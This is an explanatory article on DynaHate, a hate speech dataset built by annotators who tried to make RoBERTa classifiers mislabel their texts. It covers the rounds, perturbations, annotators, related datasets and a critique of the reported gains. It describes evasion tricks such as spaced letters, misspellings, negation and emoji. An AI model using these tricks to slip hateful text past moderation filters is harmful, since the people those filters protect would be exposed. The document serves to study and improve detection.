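# DynaHate: a hate speech dataset written to fool its own classifier

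## Why a hate speech dataset was built by trying to fool a classifier

DynaHate is a dataset of 41,255 English texts, each labeled hateful or not hateful, for training and testing software that detects hate speech. Twenty trained annotators wrote the texts between September 2020 and January 2021, trying to make a live classifier mislabel them. They worked in four rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the latest texts, and the annotators tried to fool that one in the next round.

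Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the University of Sheffield and Facebook AI Research created the dataset. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues described the method and released the data in *Learning from the Worst* (2020), and the final version appeared in 2021 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They didn't give the dataset a short name. It is usually called DynaHate, but other papers call it Dynamic, DYN21 or LFTW (the initials of the paper's title). LFTW can also mean the classifier that the team released with the data.

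A hate speech classifier assigns a label to a piece of text. Developers usually build one by taking a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned the general patterns of a language from large amounts of text, and training it further on thousands of posts that people have labelled by hand. Social media companies use these classifiers to filter posts and flag suspect ones for human moderators. A classifier can mark a harmless post as hateful (a false positive) or let a hateful one through (a false negative). How often it makes either mistake depends heavily on the labelled posts, and by 2020 there was much evidence that the available ones were poor.

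### What the annotators counted as hate

Vidgen and colleagues took their definition of hate from a 2012 paper by William Warner and Julia Hirschberg. Hate is abuse aimed at people for a characteristic that marks them as a group, such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender. Telling someone that they are a joke and that nobody respects them is abuse, but it is not hate under this definition because it doesn't target such a characteristic. Swearing about a bad day is not hate either.

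The team divided hate into five types. Derogation openly attacks or demeans a group, while animosity does so by implication. Threatening language expresses or encourages an intention to harm. Support for hateful entities means glorifying hateful acts, organisations or people, and dehumanisation means describing a group as less than human, for instance as insects or rats.

The definition also counts only vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups as targets. The annotators had a list of 29 identities to focus on, including women, Muslims, refugees, Polish people and the working class, plus a few combinations such as Muslim women. Men, white people and heterosexuals were out of scope, so an attack on white people for being white is labelled "not hateful", however vicious the wording. This policy is defensible, but a classifier trained on DynaHate learns it from the labels. A platform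 whose rules protect every race and both sexes equally would want some of those labels reversed.

### Faults in the older data

Most of the problems with earlier datasets arise because hate is rare. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 public datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, and wrote that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online talk. At that rate, someone who labels 10,000 random posts can expect fewer than a hundred abusive ones. Many dataset makers therefore searched for posts by keyword or hashtag, or collected them from users and communities already known for abuse. These methods raise the share of abuse, and the 63 datasets were on average 36.7% abusive (counting abuse of every kind, not only hate).

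A keyword search finds only posts that contain the keyword, correctly spelled. It misses disguised spellings and hate that uses no offensive word, and it can make the keyword itself look like a sign of hate. Searching by user can fill a dataset with the writing of a few people. Vidgen and Derczynski note that in one much-cited Twitter dataset, two people wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one person wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well on it by recognising how three people write. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores on popular datasets fell sharply under more realistic conditions that reduced this kind of bias. The effect was most notable for datasets built from focused searches instead of random samples.

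Twitter supplied posts to 39 of the 63 datasets, largely because its data was easy to download. (*Learning from the Worst* cites the same review but gives the figure as 27, or 43%; the review itself counts 39.) Tweets are short, and the people who write them are not typical of people online, let alone of people in general.

Some of the most popular datasets also contained little hate to learn from. In *HateCheck*, a set of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on two widely used Twitter datasets in which 5.8% and 5.0% of posts were hateful. The first has 24,783 tweets, so only about 1,400 hateful ones have to represent every targeted group and every way of attacking it.

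Their two classifiers, trained on such data, often mistook counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, for hate speech. For example, a sentence that tells somebody to stop calling Muslims disgusting has to repeat some of the words it objects to. On sentences of this pattern, with various groups filled in, the two classifiers were right 29.1% and 29.8% of the time and marked the rest as hateful. Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, was right 18.4% of the time. Sometimes the name of a group is enough to cause a false positive. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), by Lucas Dixon and colleagues, describes a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to the statement "I am a gay man". The paper traces errors of this sort to imbalances in the training data.

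False negatives were just as easy to produce. When Röttger and colleagues put spaces between the letters of a word in each hateful sentence, which hardly slows a human reader, the two classifiers detected only 43.9% and 37.6% of the sentences.

The usual way of testing a classifier does not reveal gaps in its training data. Developers set aside about a tenth of a dataset, train the classifier on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same search of the same website, so they have the same gaps. Something outside the dataset has to find them, and a person trying to fool the classifier is a natural candidate.

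### Writing against a model

Adversarial data collection means having people write examples that a model gets wrong, then using those examples to train or test models. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied it to offensive language in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, a year before DynaHate. They trained a BERT classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers for messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They then retrained the classifier with the new messages and repeated the process, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. For comparison, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier.

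Workers writing the adversarial messages could no longer rely on swear words, so they had to be offensive in other ways. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared two to three times as often in the adversarial messages. Figurative language was also more common in them, based on a closer reading of 100 messages from each collection.

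Retraining on these messages helped the classifier handle new ones like them. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 67.6 on fresh adversarial messages, while its counterpart trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. However, adversarial training lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0. Dinan and colleagues also had their workers write only offensive messages that the classifier might miss. The safe examples came from an existing collection of small talk, so nobody was looking for harmless sentences that the classifier might mistake for offensive ones. DynaHate's annotators looked for both kinds of error.

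*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) expanded the same idea into a much larger procedure for natural language inference, a task unrelated to hate speech. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A writer received a passage and one of the three answers, then wrote statements to fit that answer until the model chose a different one or the writer ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Two other people checked each apparent success, in case the model was right and the writer wrong, and a third broke ties. After each round, the team trained a stronger model and started again.

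Over three rounds this produced more than 160,000 training examples. The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the checks fell from 18% in the first round to between 8% and 9% in the next two. Nie and colleagues also used some writers' work only for testing, because a model can learn the habits of particular writers and look better than it is. DynaHate had twenty annotators, so it was more exposed to this problem than a crowdsourced dataset, and its test sets partly use the same safeguard.

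Collecting data this way requires software that shows writers the model's answer immediately. Facebook AI Research and several universities built Dynabench, an open-source platform that runs in a web browser, for this purpose. A writer enters an example, sees the model's prediction, and can explain why the model failed. Other people then check the example. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the platform with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech, the last of which is DynaHate. The researchers hired and trained annotators for the hate speech task instead of paying a crowd because they considered online hate too complex to judge without training and support. Douwe Kiela, who led the platform, also co-wrote *Adversarial NLI* and *Learning from the Worst*.

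### Changing a text just enough

DynaHate also drew on work on a different weakness, which is that a classifier can reach the right answer through a feature that merely tends to accompany it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested for this with film reviews. They asked crowdworkers to turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing only what was necessary. One review called a scene one of the worst in any sports movie and gave a rating of 3 stars out of 10. A worker made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and 3 to 8.

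A small neural network trained on the original reviews was right about 79.3% of the originals and 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would get about half. With both versions in its training data it reached 81.7% and 92.0%. The reason is simple enough. If horror films mostly get bad reviews, a model can treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review, but once every review has a twin with the same genre and the opposite verdict, the genre predicts nothing. (BERT lost much less on the edited reviews than the small network did.)

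*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used such edits to test models and introduced the term DynaHate's makers use for them, "contrast sets". For a text $x$ and a measure $d$ of how much two texts differ, the texts $x'$ with $d(x, x') < \epsilon$ and their correct labels show where the true boundary between labels runs near $x$. A contrast set is a sample of these nearby texts, typically ones whose correct label differs from that of $x$. In practice there is no formula for $d$, so experts judge what counts as a small change. A model passes only if it labels every text in the set correctly. On ten existing datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

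Changing one word can turn hate speech into text that isn't hateful, as when "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Both sentences mention the same group but have different labels, so a classifier that labels text by whether it mentions immigrants must get one of them wrong.

Gardner and colleagues wanted no model involved while people made the edits, because a writer who sees one model's answers ends up collecting examples of that model's particular weaknesses. Adversarial writing relies on seeing those answers, so Vidgen and colleagues used the two methods for separate tasks. Annotators wrote original entries to try to fool the live classifier, and from the second round on they also made minimal edits, which the project calls perturbations, without seeing its answers. The perturbations went into the training data, as in the film review study, and also into the test data. As far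 as Vidgen and colleagues knew, nobody had combined the two methods in one system for detecting hate speech before.

### Macro F1 and HateCheck

Two yardsticks recur in work on DynaHate. The first, macro F1, exists because plain accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and that a classifier flags 40 posts, 25 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, is 25/40, or 62.5%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flagged, is 25/50, or 50%. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

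$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which here gives 55.6%. The same sum for the non-hateful posts, of which the classifier labelled 935 out of 950 correctly, gives 97.9%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 76.7%. Accuracy would have been 96%, and a classifier that never flagged anything would still have had 95%, though its macro F1 would be only 48.7%. Averages that weight each class by its size have the same defect as accuracy: Dinan and colleagues' first classifier scored 96.7% on a weighted F1 and 83.4% on the offensive class alone. On evenly split data, which DynaHate nearly is at 54% hateful, tossing a coin gives a macro F1 of about 50%.

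The second benchmark, HateCheck, contains 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful sentences, such as threats, hate phrased as a question, or hate with letters missing. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, including counter speech, slurs that the target group has reclaimed, and abuse of objects or professions. Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. They produced most of the sentences from templates, filling in seven target groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All seven are also on DynaHate's list, so the exclusion of men and white people does not affect the results. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the approach to ten more languages.

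HateCheck's cases are deliberately clear-cut. They average about nine words, and Röttger and colleagues left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. A bad result on a group of cases therefore points to a definite weakness, but a good result shows only that the classifier doesn't have that weakness in the form tested, and Röttger and colleagues warn against concluding more. HateCheck is also not a fully independent test of DynaHate, because Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, which ran at about the same time.

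## How the four rounds of writing, altering and checking worked

Suppose an annotator working on DynaHate thought of the sentence "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood", one of the harmless examples that Vidgen and colleagues list. The annotator would type it into Dynabench and label it "not hateful". The target model, the classifier that annotators were trying to fool in that round, would immediately produce its own label. If that label was "hateful", perhaps because "black" often appears in racist complaints about neighbourhoods, the annotator had found an error and could look for more like it. Otherwise, the annotator could try something else.

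As in *Adversarial NLI*, an entry that seemed to fool the classifier might simply have been mislabeled by its writer, so other annotators checked the labels. In the first round, one person checked each entry, and anything that person marked as incorrect went to expert annotators. The experts received 1,011 entries, threw out 385, and settled the label or lightly edited the text of the rest.

From the second round on, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the model. They could mark it correct or incorrect, or flag it as unrealistic or as hateful but labelled with the wrong type or target. An entry with two objections went to an expert. Vidgen and colleagues describe no such check for original entries that the model had labelled correctly, so those labels seem to rest on the writer's judgement.

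At the end of each round (R1 to R4), the researchers put 80% of the entries into a training set, 10% into a development set for tuning and 10% into a test set. After every round except R4, they trained a new target model on a mixture of old and new data. All the target models used the same version of RoBERTa, so they differed mainly in their training data. The first model, M1, was trained only on R0, a pool of 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets, and 22% of the entries were hateful or toxic. M2 added the data from R1, M3 added R2, and M4 added R3.

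### From free invention to real posts

In R1 the annotators could write whatever they liked, using any weakness they noticed in M1's answers. They produced 11,157 entries, 65% of them hateful. Sometimes an annotator entered the same text twice, or two annotators wrote the same text. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) explain in the notes released with the data, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset*, that all the duplicates are in R1 and that a later version of the file leaves them out.

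In R2 the team assigned the annotators "pivots", which are types of tricky sentence taken from earlier research. Ten were for hateful entries, including rhetorical questions, convoluted sentences, rare insults in place of common ones, hate phrased with words like "love", and three kinds of misspelling. One of the ten was for hateful statements without any feature likely to fool the model. The other 12 pivots were for harmless entries that a crude classifier might flag, such as counter speech, swearing, personal abuse, and attacks on objects, animals, ideas or institutions. One of these was for words that can name a group but don't do so in the sentence, such as "black" in "black cat".

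In R3, the annotators used real hate they found online as inspiration. They had to make at least one substantial change before submitting it to the model, so even these entries are not verbatim posts. R4 kept this procedure but gave each annotator a target identity, such as Muslims or women. The annotators read forums relevant to that identity to find subtle hate, and also looked for harmless text that a classifier might misjudge, such as neutral discussion of the group.

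### Perturbations

Half of the entries in R2, R3 and R4 are perturbations, which are entries minimally edited to reverse their labels. One of the paper's examples is "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", which would be hateful without the word "not".

Another edit keeps the insult but changes its target. If an annotator redirects an insult from black people to "the local council", the sentence is no longer hateful, and a classifier that has learned to treat insults as hate will mislabel it. Annotators also turned hostile sentences into friendly ones ("It's wonderful having gay people round here") or quoted a hateful remark to comment on it.

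Annotators were told to make perturbations that were realistic, clearly met the definition of the new label, and varied in their targets and methods. They were to change as little as possible while meeting these three requirements, so some edits are larger than the minimum needed to change the label.

Annotators wrote the perturbations (about 15,000 entries, or 36% of the dataset) without feedback from the model, so these entries are not attempts to fool it. The other 26,000 or so entries are attempts to fool the model, but many of them failed (a little under half in R1 and nearly three quarters in R4).

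One other annotator checked each perturbation and, if they objected, it went to an expert. Even so, 18 perturbations have the same label as their original entry. The team noticed this only after finishing the paper and left them in the dataset. Users can find them because each perturbation is listed with the ID of its original.

### Labels and agreement

Hateful entries from R2 onwards have a type and at least one target as well as the basic label. The annotators did not record type or target in R1, so about a third of the hateful entries lack them.

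| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | – | 3,574 | 3,206 | 3,127 | 9,907 |
| Animosity | – | 758 | 1,206 | 1,475 | 3,439 |
| Dehumanisation | – | 261 | 315 | 330 | 906 |
| Threatening language | – | 376 | 148 | 82 | 606 |
| Support for hateful entities | – | 41 | 104 | 62 | 207 |
| Hateful, type not recorded | 7,197 | – | – | – | 7,197 |
| Not hateful | 3,960 | 4,986 | 4,971 | 5,076 | 18,993 |
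| All entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 | 41,255 |

Black people (2,278 entries) and women (2,192) are the most common targets, followed by Jewish people (1,293), Muslims (1,144), trans people (972), gay people (875) and immigrants (823). Disabled people, refugees and Arabs make up the rest of the top ten, with 400 to 600 entries each. Threats and support for hateful entities are so rare that a classifier has few examples to learn from, and R4 has only 82 threats.

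To measure how far the checkers agreed, Vidgen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if people assigned the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For two labels used equally often, $D_e$ is about a half, so an alpha of 0.815 would mean that two people disagree about 9% of the time, and an alpha of 0.52 would mean about 24%.

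Alpha for the original entries was 0.815 in R2, 0.55 in R3 and 0.52 in R4; the paper gives no figure for R1. To explain the drop, Vidgen and colleagues point to the growing share of animosity, which rose from 15% of hateful entries in R2 to 24% in R3 and 29% in R4. People tend to disagree more about implied hate than about open attacks. R2 also contained many formulaic sentences, which the team later banned, and these were probably easy to agree on. Every flag counts as a vote of "incorrect" in these figures, so some of the measured disagreement is about realism or the type of hate.

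Expert rulings mattered more in R3 and R4. The experts reviewed 760 entries in R2, 981 in R3 and 967 in R4, including perturbations. This approach fits what *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the guidelines' view of hate whatever their own opinion. A platform that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs data of this kind. Descriptive annotation instead records people's differing views. Most hate speech datasets also have a single final label per text, and the most common way to choose it is a simple majority vote, used for 48 datasets according to the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025). The released version of DynaHate gives the final label and the writer's ID but not the checkers' votes, so users can't tell which entries the checkers disagreed about.

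### The twenty annotators

Two experts in online hate supervised the work. Ten annotators worked for 12 weeks, and ten more joined for the last four. Each annotator completed a test assignment, an introductory session, half a day of training and at least one individual session. Annotators had a short meeting every working day and could message the experts with questions at any time. The experts gave feedback after each round and added detail to the guidelines.

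Annotators earned £16 an hour, roughly 50% above the local living wage of £10.85, including for training and meetings. The team followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring people who work with abusive content, and the project leaders supervised visits to hateful websites. The team hired so few people partly out of concern for their welfare.

Thirteen of the twenty annotators were women, and all were between 18 and 39. Fourteen had a master's degree or a doctorate, twelve were British, and fourteen were native English speakers. Fourteen identified as white, four as Middle Eastern and two as having more than one ethnicity. None identified solely as Black, though Black people are the most common target in the dataset. Eleven had themselves been targets of online abuse. The team deserves credit for publishing these details, since 78 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, more than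 half, come with no information about their annotators.

Three of the twenty annotators wrote almost 35% of the entries, according to *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), a study of classifiers that take annotators' habits into account.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whose judgement DynaHate's labels match. They asked 484 online volunteers to rate 300 DynaHate entries, averaged the ratings within each demographic group, and measured how closely each average followed the original labels. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.69 for white volunteers, 0.57 for Asian, 0.56 for Black and 0.43 for Latino volunteers. It was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. The groups that matched best resemble the annotators, and Santy and colleagues suggest that annotators' backgrounds shape the labels.

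However, some of the gap may come from group size. White volunteers supplied 1,831 ratings, about six per entry, while Black volunteers supplied 287, fewer than one per entry. An average of six ratings varies less by chance than a single rating, and that alone would raise the correlation for white volunteers. The study gives good reason to suspect that the labels are biased towards one group's judgement, but it doesn't establish by how much.

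### Faults found after R2

When the team reviewed R2, it found that annotators had been using templates. They entered sentences of the form "[Identity] are [negative attribute]" again and again with different groups. In discussion sessions, the annotators explained that they wanted to cover many identities, as the project had asked, and that they could raise their success rate by repeating a sentence that had fooled the model. A model trained on many copies of one pattern soon learns the pattern and learns little else from the copies, so the team banned templates.

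Some annotators had also written sentences that nobody would post, because they were trying to satisfy their assigned pivots. The team stressed realism more in the guidelines, and in R3 the annotators worked from real posts.

The remaining fault was in how the team first split R2. Every annotator's work appeared in both the training and test sets, and the models scored well. When the researchers tested on entries from annotators whose work was left out of training, the scores "dropped substantially". (The paper doesn't give the size of the drop.) So the models had scored well partly by learning particular annotators' writing, a problem that older Twitter datasets also had.

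The team responded by changing the test sets for all rounds. About half of each test set now comes from annotators whose work appears nowhere in that round's training or development data, and the rest comes from annotators whose work does. This is an improvement, but a model can still benefit from having trained on other entries by the people who wrote the second half. The team also held out only one to four annotators per round, and where it held out one, about half of the test set reflects a single person's habits.

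### Three more rounds, with emoji

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the process a few months later with hate expressed through emoji. Ten trained annotators worked for three weeks, one round a week, against a model trained on R0 to R4. Each entry had to contain at least one emoji, and annotators then perturbed it by changing either the emoji or the words, but not both. They produced 5,912 entries, half of them perturbations.

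Kirk and colleagues had two annotators check every entry and every perturbation, whereas DynaHate had one check each perturbation. In 75 of roughly 2,950 pairs, a majority of the three people who labelled the text decided the edit had not reversed the label. DynaHate's rate was much lower, at 18 in about 15,000, and the closer checking may be part of the reason for the difference. Kirk and colleagues also dropped the category of support for hateful entities because it had caused confusion.

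In the first week, over 60% of the original entries fooled the model. Training on that week's data, about 2,000 entries, raised its F1 score on the emoji test sets from 0.49 to 0.77, while its score on DynaHate's own test sets fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. The next two weeks brought no measurable improvement, with the emoji score staying at about 0.76. Annotators had moved from replacing words with emoji to irony and mockery, which may be harder for the model to learn from so few examples. Kirk and colleagues also warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simplistic or unrealistic entries.

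### Helping annotators find examples in German

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried to solve that problem in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. Their German dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 entries, 42.4% of them hateful. In the first of its four rounds, annotators invented entries without help, as in DynaHate's R1. They received a different kind of help in each later round.

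In the second round, the researchers machine-translated DynaHate into German and ran their target model on it. Where the model's prediction differed from the original English label, an annotator decided whether the translation was a valid example. This yielded 3,996 entries, and annotators added another 138 of their own. In the third round, the researchers ran the model on a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so the 8,056 sentences it marked as hateful were probably false positives. Annotators checked those marked with the highest confidence and kept more than 3,200, nearly all harmless. In the last round, annotators edited existing entries to reverse the label, much as DynaHate's annotators did, but started from entries the model had misclassified or classified with low confidence.

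To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 entries from each to the same set of ordinary training data. They then tested the model on the German part of *Multilingual HateCheck*, where its accuracy had started at 76.8%.

| 800 entries added from | Share hateful in that source | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Free invention | 46.0% | +2.8 |
| Translated entries | 73.6% | +1.2 |
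| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| Edited entries | 39.4% | +1.3 |
| All four rounds mixed | 42.4% | +9.8 |

The translations and newspaper sentences look weak here, probably because their labels were unbalanced. Adding the translations, which were mostly hateful, made the model more likely to label sentences as hateful. Its accuracy on neutral sentences that mention a protected group fell from 35.7% to 4.3%, while adding the edited entries raised it to 93.6%. Label balance can't explain why the mixture worked so well, because free invention and editing had similar shares of hate and improved the model far less, so variety in how people find examples seems to help.

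Training on all of GAHD raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points, both on GAHD's own test set and on German HateCheck, and slightly lowered it on ordinary posts. The gain was large partly because the original model started from a low score, having trained on only about 5,200 posts, to which GAHD added 7,701 entries. Goldzycher and colleagues did not test whether adding the same number of ordinary posts would have helped as much. They also split GAHD at random without holding out any annotators, so the score on its own test set may be higher because the model had trained on the same annotators' writing, as happened with DynaHate's R2 scores. The similar gain on German HateCheck, which GAHD's annotators did not write, is better evidence that the model improved.

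## What the paper measured, and how far the method explains the gains

Vidgen and colleagues measured progress in three ways. They counted how often each target model mislabelled the entries of its own round, scored all four models on the same test sets, and ran them on HateCheck. The table shows the first measure and the R4 test set scores from the second.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
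| Error rate in its own round | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| – on hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| – on non-hateful entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Macro F1 on the R4 test set | 60.91 | 60.87 | 74.83 | 75.97 |

The paper's prose swaps the error rates for hateful and non-hateful entries, but its table has them right. R1 has 7,197 hateful entries and 3,960 non-hateful ones, so the rates shown here give a total of 54.7%, while swapping them would give 59.1%. For R4, the paper also breaks down M4's errors by type of hate: 44.5% for animosity, 26.9% for derogation, 21.1% for dehumanisation, 18.3% for threats and 49.2% for support for hateful entities. Weighting these by the number of entries of each type gives about 32%, which matches the hateful row.

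M1 and M2 had higher error rates on harmless text than on hateful text, while M3 and M4 had higher error rates on hateful text.

### Why the error rate is a weak yardstick

The error rate halved between R1 and R4, but the annotators and their instructions changed along with the model. In R1 the annotators were still learning and had no guidance on how to fool a classifier. In R2 they had pivots, and from R3 on they worked from real posts and could no longer use templates.

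The first version of the paper, from December 2020, covers only three rounds. In it, Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling error rate understates the improvement, because the annotators had become better at fooling models. That is plausible, but banning templates and insisting on realism made the annotators' job harder, which would lower the error rate even if the model stayed the same. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

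The mix of entries also greatly affects M2's error rate. The first version breaks down the errors by pivot. Among non-hateful entries, M2 misclassified 70% of counter speech, 68% of neutral or positive talk about a group, and 55% of entries with profanity, but only 5% of the 774 entries without a deliberate trick. Leaving out those 774 would have raised its error rate on non-hateful originals from 51% to about 61%, with no change to the model. Among hateful entries, by contrast, M2 misclassified 66% of those without a trick, 36% of those with rare insults, and 20% of those with misspellings that swapped characters.

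From R2 on, the published error rates also seem to include the perturbations, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's answers. The paper's overall error rate of 36.6% matches the rates for each round only if the rounds are weighted by their full size, including perturbations. The paper's first version reports that M3 mislabelled 35.8% of the original entries in R3, against 27.8% for the whole round, so M3 must have mislabelled only about 20% of the perturbations. R1 had no perturbations, so part of the drop in error rate after R1 comes from adding easier entries.

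This probably also explains why Kiela and colleagues report an error rate of 43.9% for the same dataset. If their figure covers only original entries, about 36% of the attempts in R2 to R4 fooled the model, which is consistent with the 35.8% for R3. Annotators trying to fool the later models would then have succeeded more often than the table suggests.

The R1 figure changed from 72.1% in the first version to 54.7% in the final one, a revision nearly as large as the reported improvement from R1 to R2.

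### Most of the gain on the R4 test set came from R2

Scores on a shared test set are better evidence because every model labels the same entries. On the R4 test set, M2 did no better than M1, M3 scored 14 points higher than M2, and M4 scored 1.1 points higher than M3. The 14-point gain came when R2 was added to the training data, and it makes up 93% of the total gain of about 15 points.

The last gain, 1.1 points from M3 to M4, is too small to mean much. It is about one standard deviation of the scores from repeated training runs. The test set also has only about 1,015 entries, so the choice of entries gives a score near 75 a standard error of about 1.4 points. The real improvement could be somewhat larger, though, because annotators wrote the original entries in R4 to fool M4 in particular, which probably lowers M4's score relative to M3's.

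The training mixtures help explain this pattern. R0 is so large that a new round of about 8,000 training entries would make up only a small part of the mixture, so the team could include several copies of the new data. They chose the number of copies by testing different mixtures on the newest round's development set, and settled on five copies of R1, 100 of R2 and one of R3.

| | Training entries | Copies | Share of M3's data | Share of M4's data |
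|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 468,928 | 1 | 36% | 35% |
| R1 | about 8,900 | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| R2 | about 8,000 | 100 | 61% | 61% |
| R3 | about 8,000 | 1 | – | 0.6% |

(These shares assume that all of R0 went into training. If the team held back a fifth of it, R2's share of M3's data would be about 66%.)

M3's training data was therefore mostly R2, and M4's was almost identical to M3's. R3 made up less than 1% of M4's mixture, so the small gain from M3 to M4 is weak evidence of whether R3 was good data. The choice of a single copy does suggest that repeating R3 more often didn't help on R3's development set.

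Vidgen and colleagues also trained models on one round at a time. The model trained only on R2 scored 77.43 on the R3 test set and 74.88 on the R4 test set. The R4 score is level with M3's and about a point below M4's. Training on about 8,000 entries from R2 worked nearly as well on R4 as training on the whole mixture, which had more than 1.3 million entries counting copies. Once R2 was available, the 468,928 older entries added almost nothing to performance on this test.

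R1's small share of M2's data, about 9%, is unlikely to explain why M2 failed to improve. In the first version of the paper, a model trained on R1 alone scored 43.86, worse than guessing, on that version's R3 test set, which consisted entirely of perturbations.

The first version gives separate development scores for original entries and perturbations, and these suggest what went wrong. An original entry and its perturbation have opposite labels, so a classifier that gives both the same label gets exactly one right. Its scores on the two kinds of entry should therefore add up to about 100, compared with 200 for a perfect classifier.

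| Trained only on | Score on R3 originals | Score on R3 perturbations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 54.3 | 69.7 | 124 |
| R1 | 67.3 | 42.8 | 110 |
| R2 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 149 |
| R3 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 141 |

The model trained on R1 was close to the bottom of this scale. It had presumably learned which words and topics go with hate, but not how a small edit can reverse the meaning. The models trained on R2 and R3, which contain perturbations, did much better. This is only weak evidence that perturbations account for a good part of the gain, because R2 differs from R1 in other ways, and because different annotators wrote the two columns, which therefore don't consist of matched pairs.

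### HateCheck

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4, though Kiela and colleagues give 94% for M4. Google's Perspective scored 77%.

Hateful sentences make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so a program that labelled everything hateful would beat M1's 60% by almost nine points. Perspective's lead over such a program is modest. Röttger and colleagues report that Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones.

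*Learning from the Worst* says the Perspective result came from the tool's "toxicity" score, but Röttger and colleagues used a different score, "identity attack", which is meant to detect hostility towards people because of their identity. They counted anything above 50% as hateful. The identity attack score makes the comparison fairer, since a general toxicity score could flag rude remarks that have nothing to do with a group. Still, Perspective's makers had not tuned the tool to this cut-off or this definition of hate.

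Most of the gain on HateCheck came with R1, which did not improve the score on the R4 test set. M2 was right on 91% of the hateful sentences and 67% of the non-hateful ones, or about 83% overall, so about 23 of the 35 points came with R1. M2 already outperformed Perspective, mostly because it made fewer mistakes on non-hateful sentences.

A likely reason is that HateCheck resembles the early rounds more than the later ones. Its sentences are invented, as R1's were, and they are blunt and short, averaging 48 characters. In the first version of the paper, original entries averaged 73 characters in R2 and 205 in R3, by which time annotators had begun to work from real posts. Training on invented sentences evidently helps with other invented sentences, but the R4 result shows that the benefit of R1 didn't extend to harder material.

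R2 resembles HateCheck even more closely, because many of its pivots correspond to particular tests. A rough pairing of the two lists gives 21 near matches, counting a pivot twice if it resembles two tests. Both lists include:

- hate phrased as a question
- letters replaced by similar-looking characters, or separated by spaces
- harmless swearing
- counter speech
- negated hate
- neutral or positive statements about a group
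- abuse of objects and of individuals

Ten of HateCheck's eleven non-hateful tests closely match one of the pivots, the exception being the test for slurs reclaimed by the group they target. The templates that annotators overused in R2 also very closely resemble those that generate many of HateCheck's sentences.

This is legitimate, since both projects drew on the same literature about where classifiers fail. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing training examples that resemble the tests a model does badly on, though they warn that these could introduce new biases. But if a model was trained on the types of sentence in a test, a high score is weaker evidence that it will classify other types correctly. The pivots may explain much of the rise from M2's 83% to 95%, but not the 83% itself, because M2 wasn't trained on any of them. Röttger and colleagues recommend using HateCheck to supplement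 test sets of real hate speech, but all of DynaHate's own test sets are synthetic.

### No comparison group

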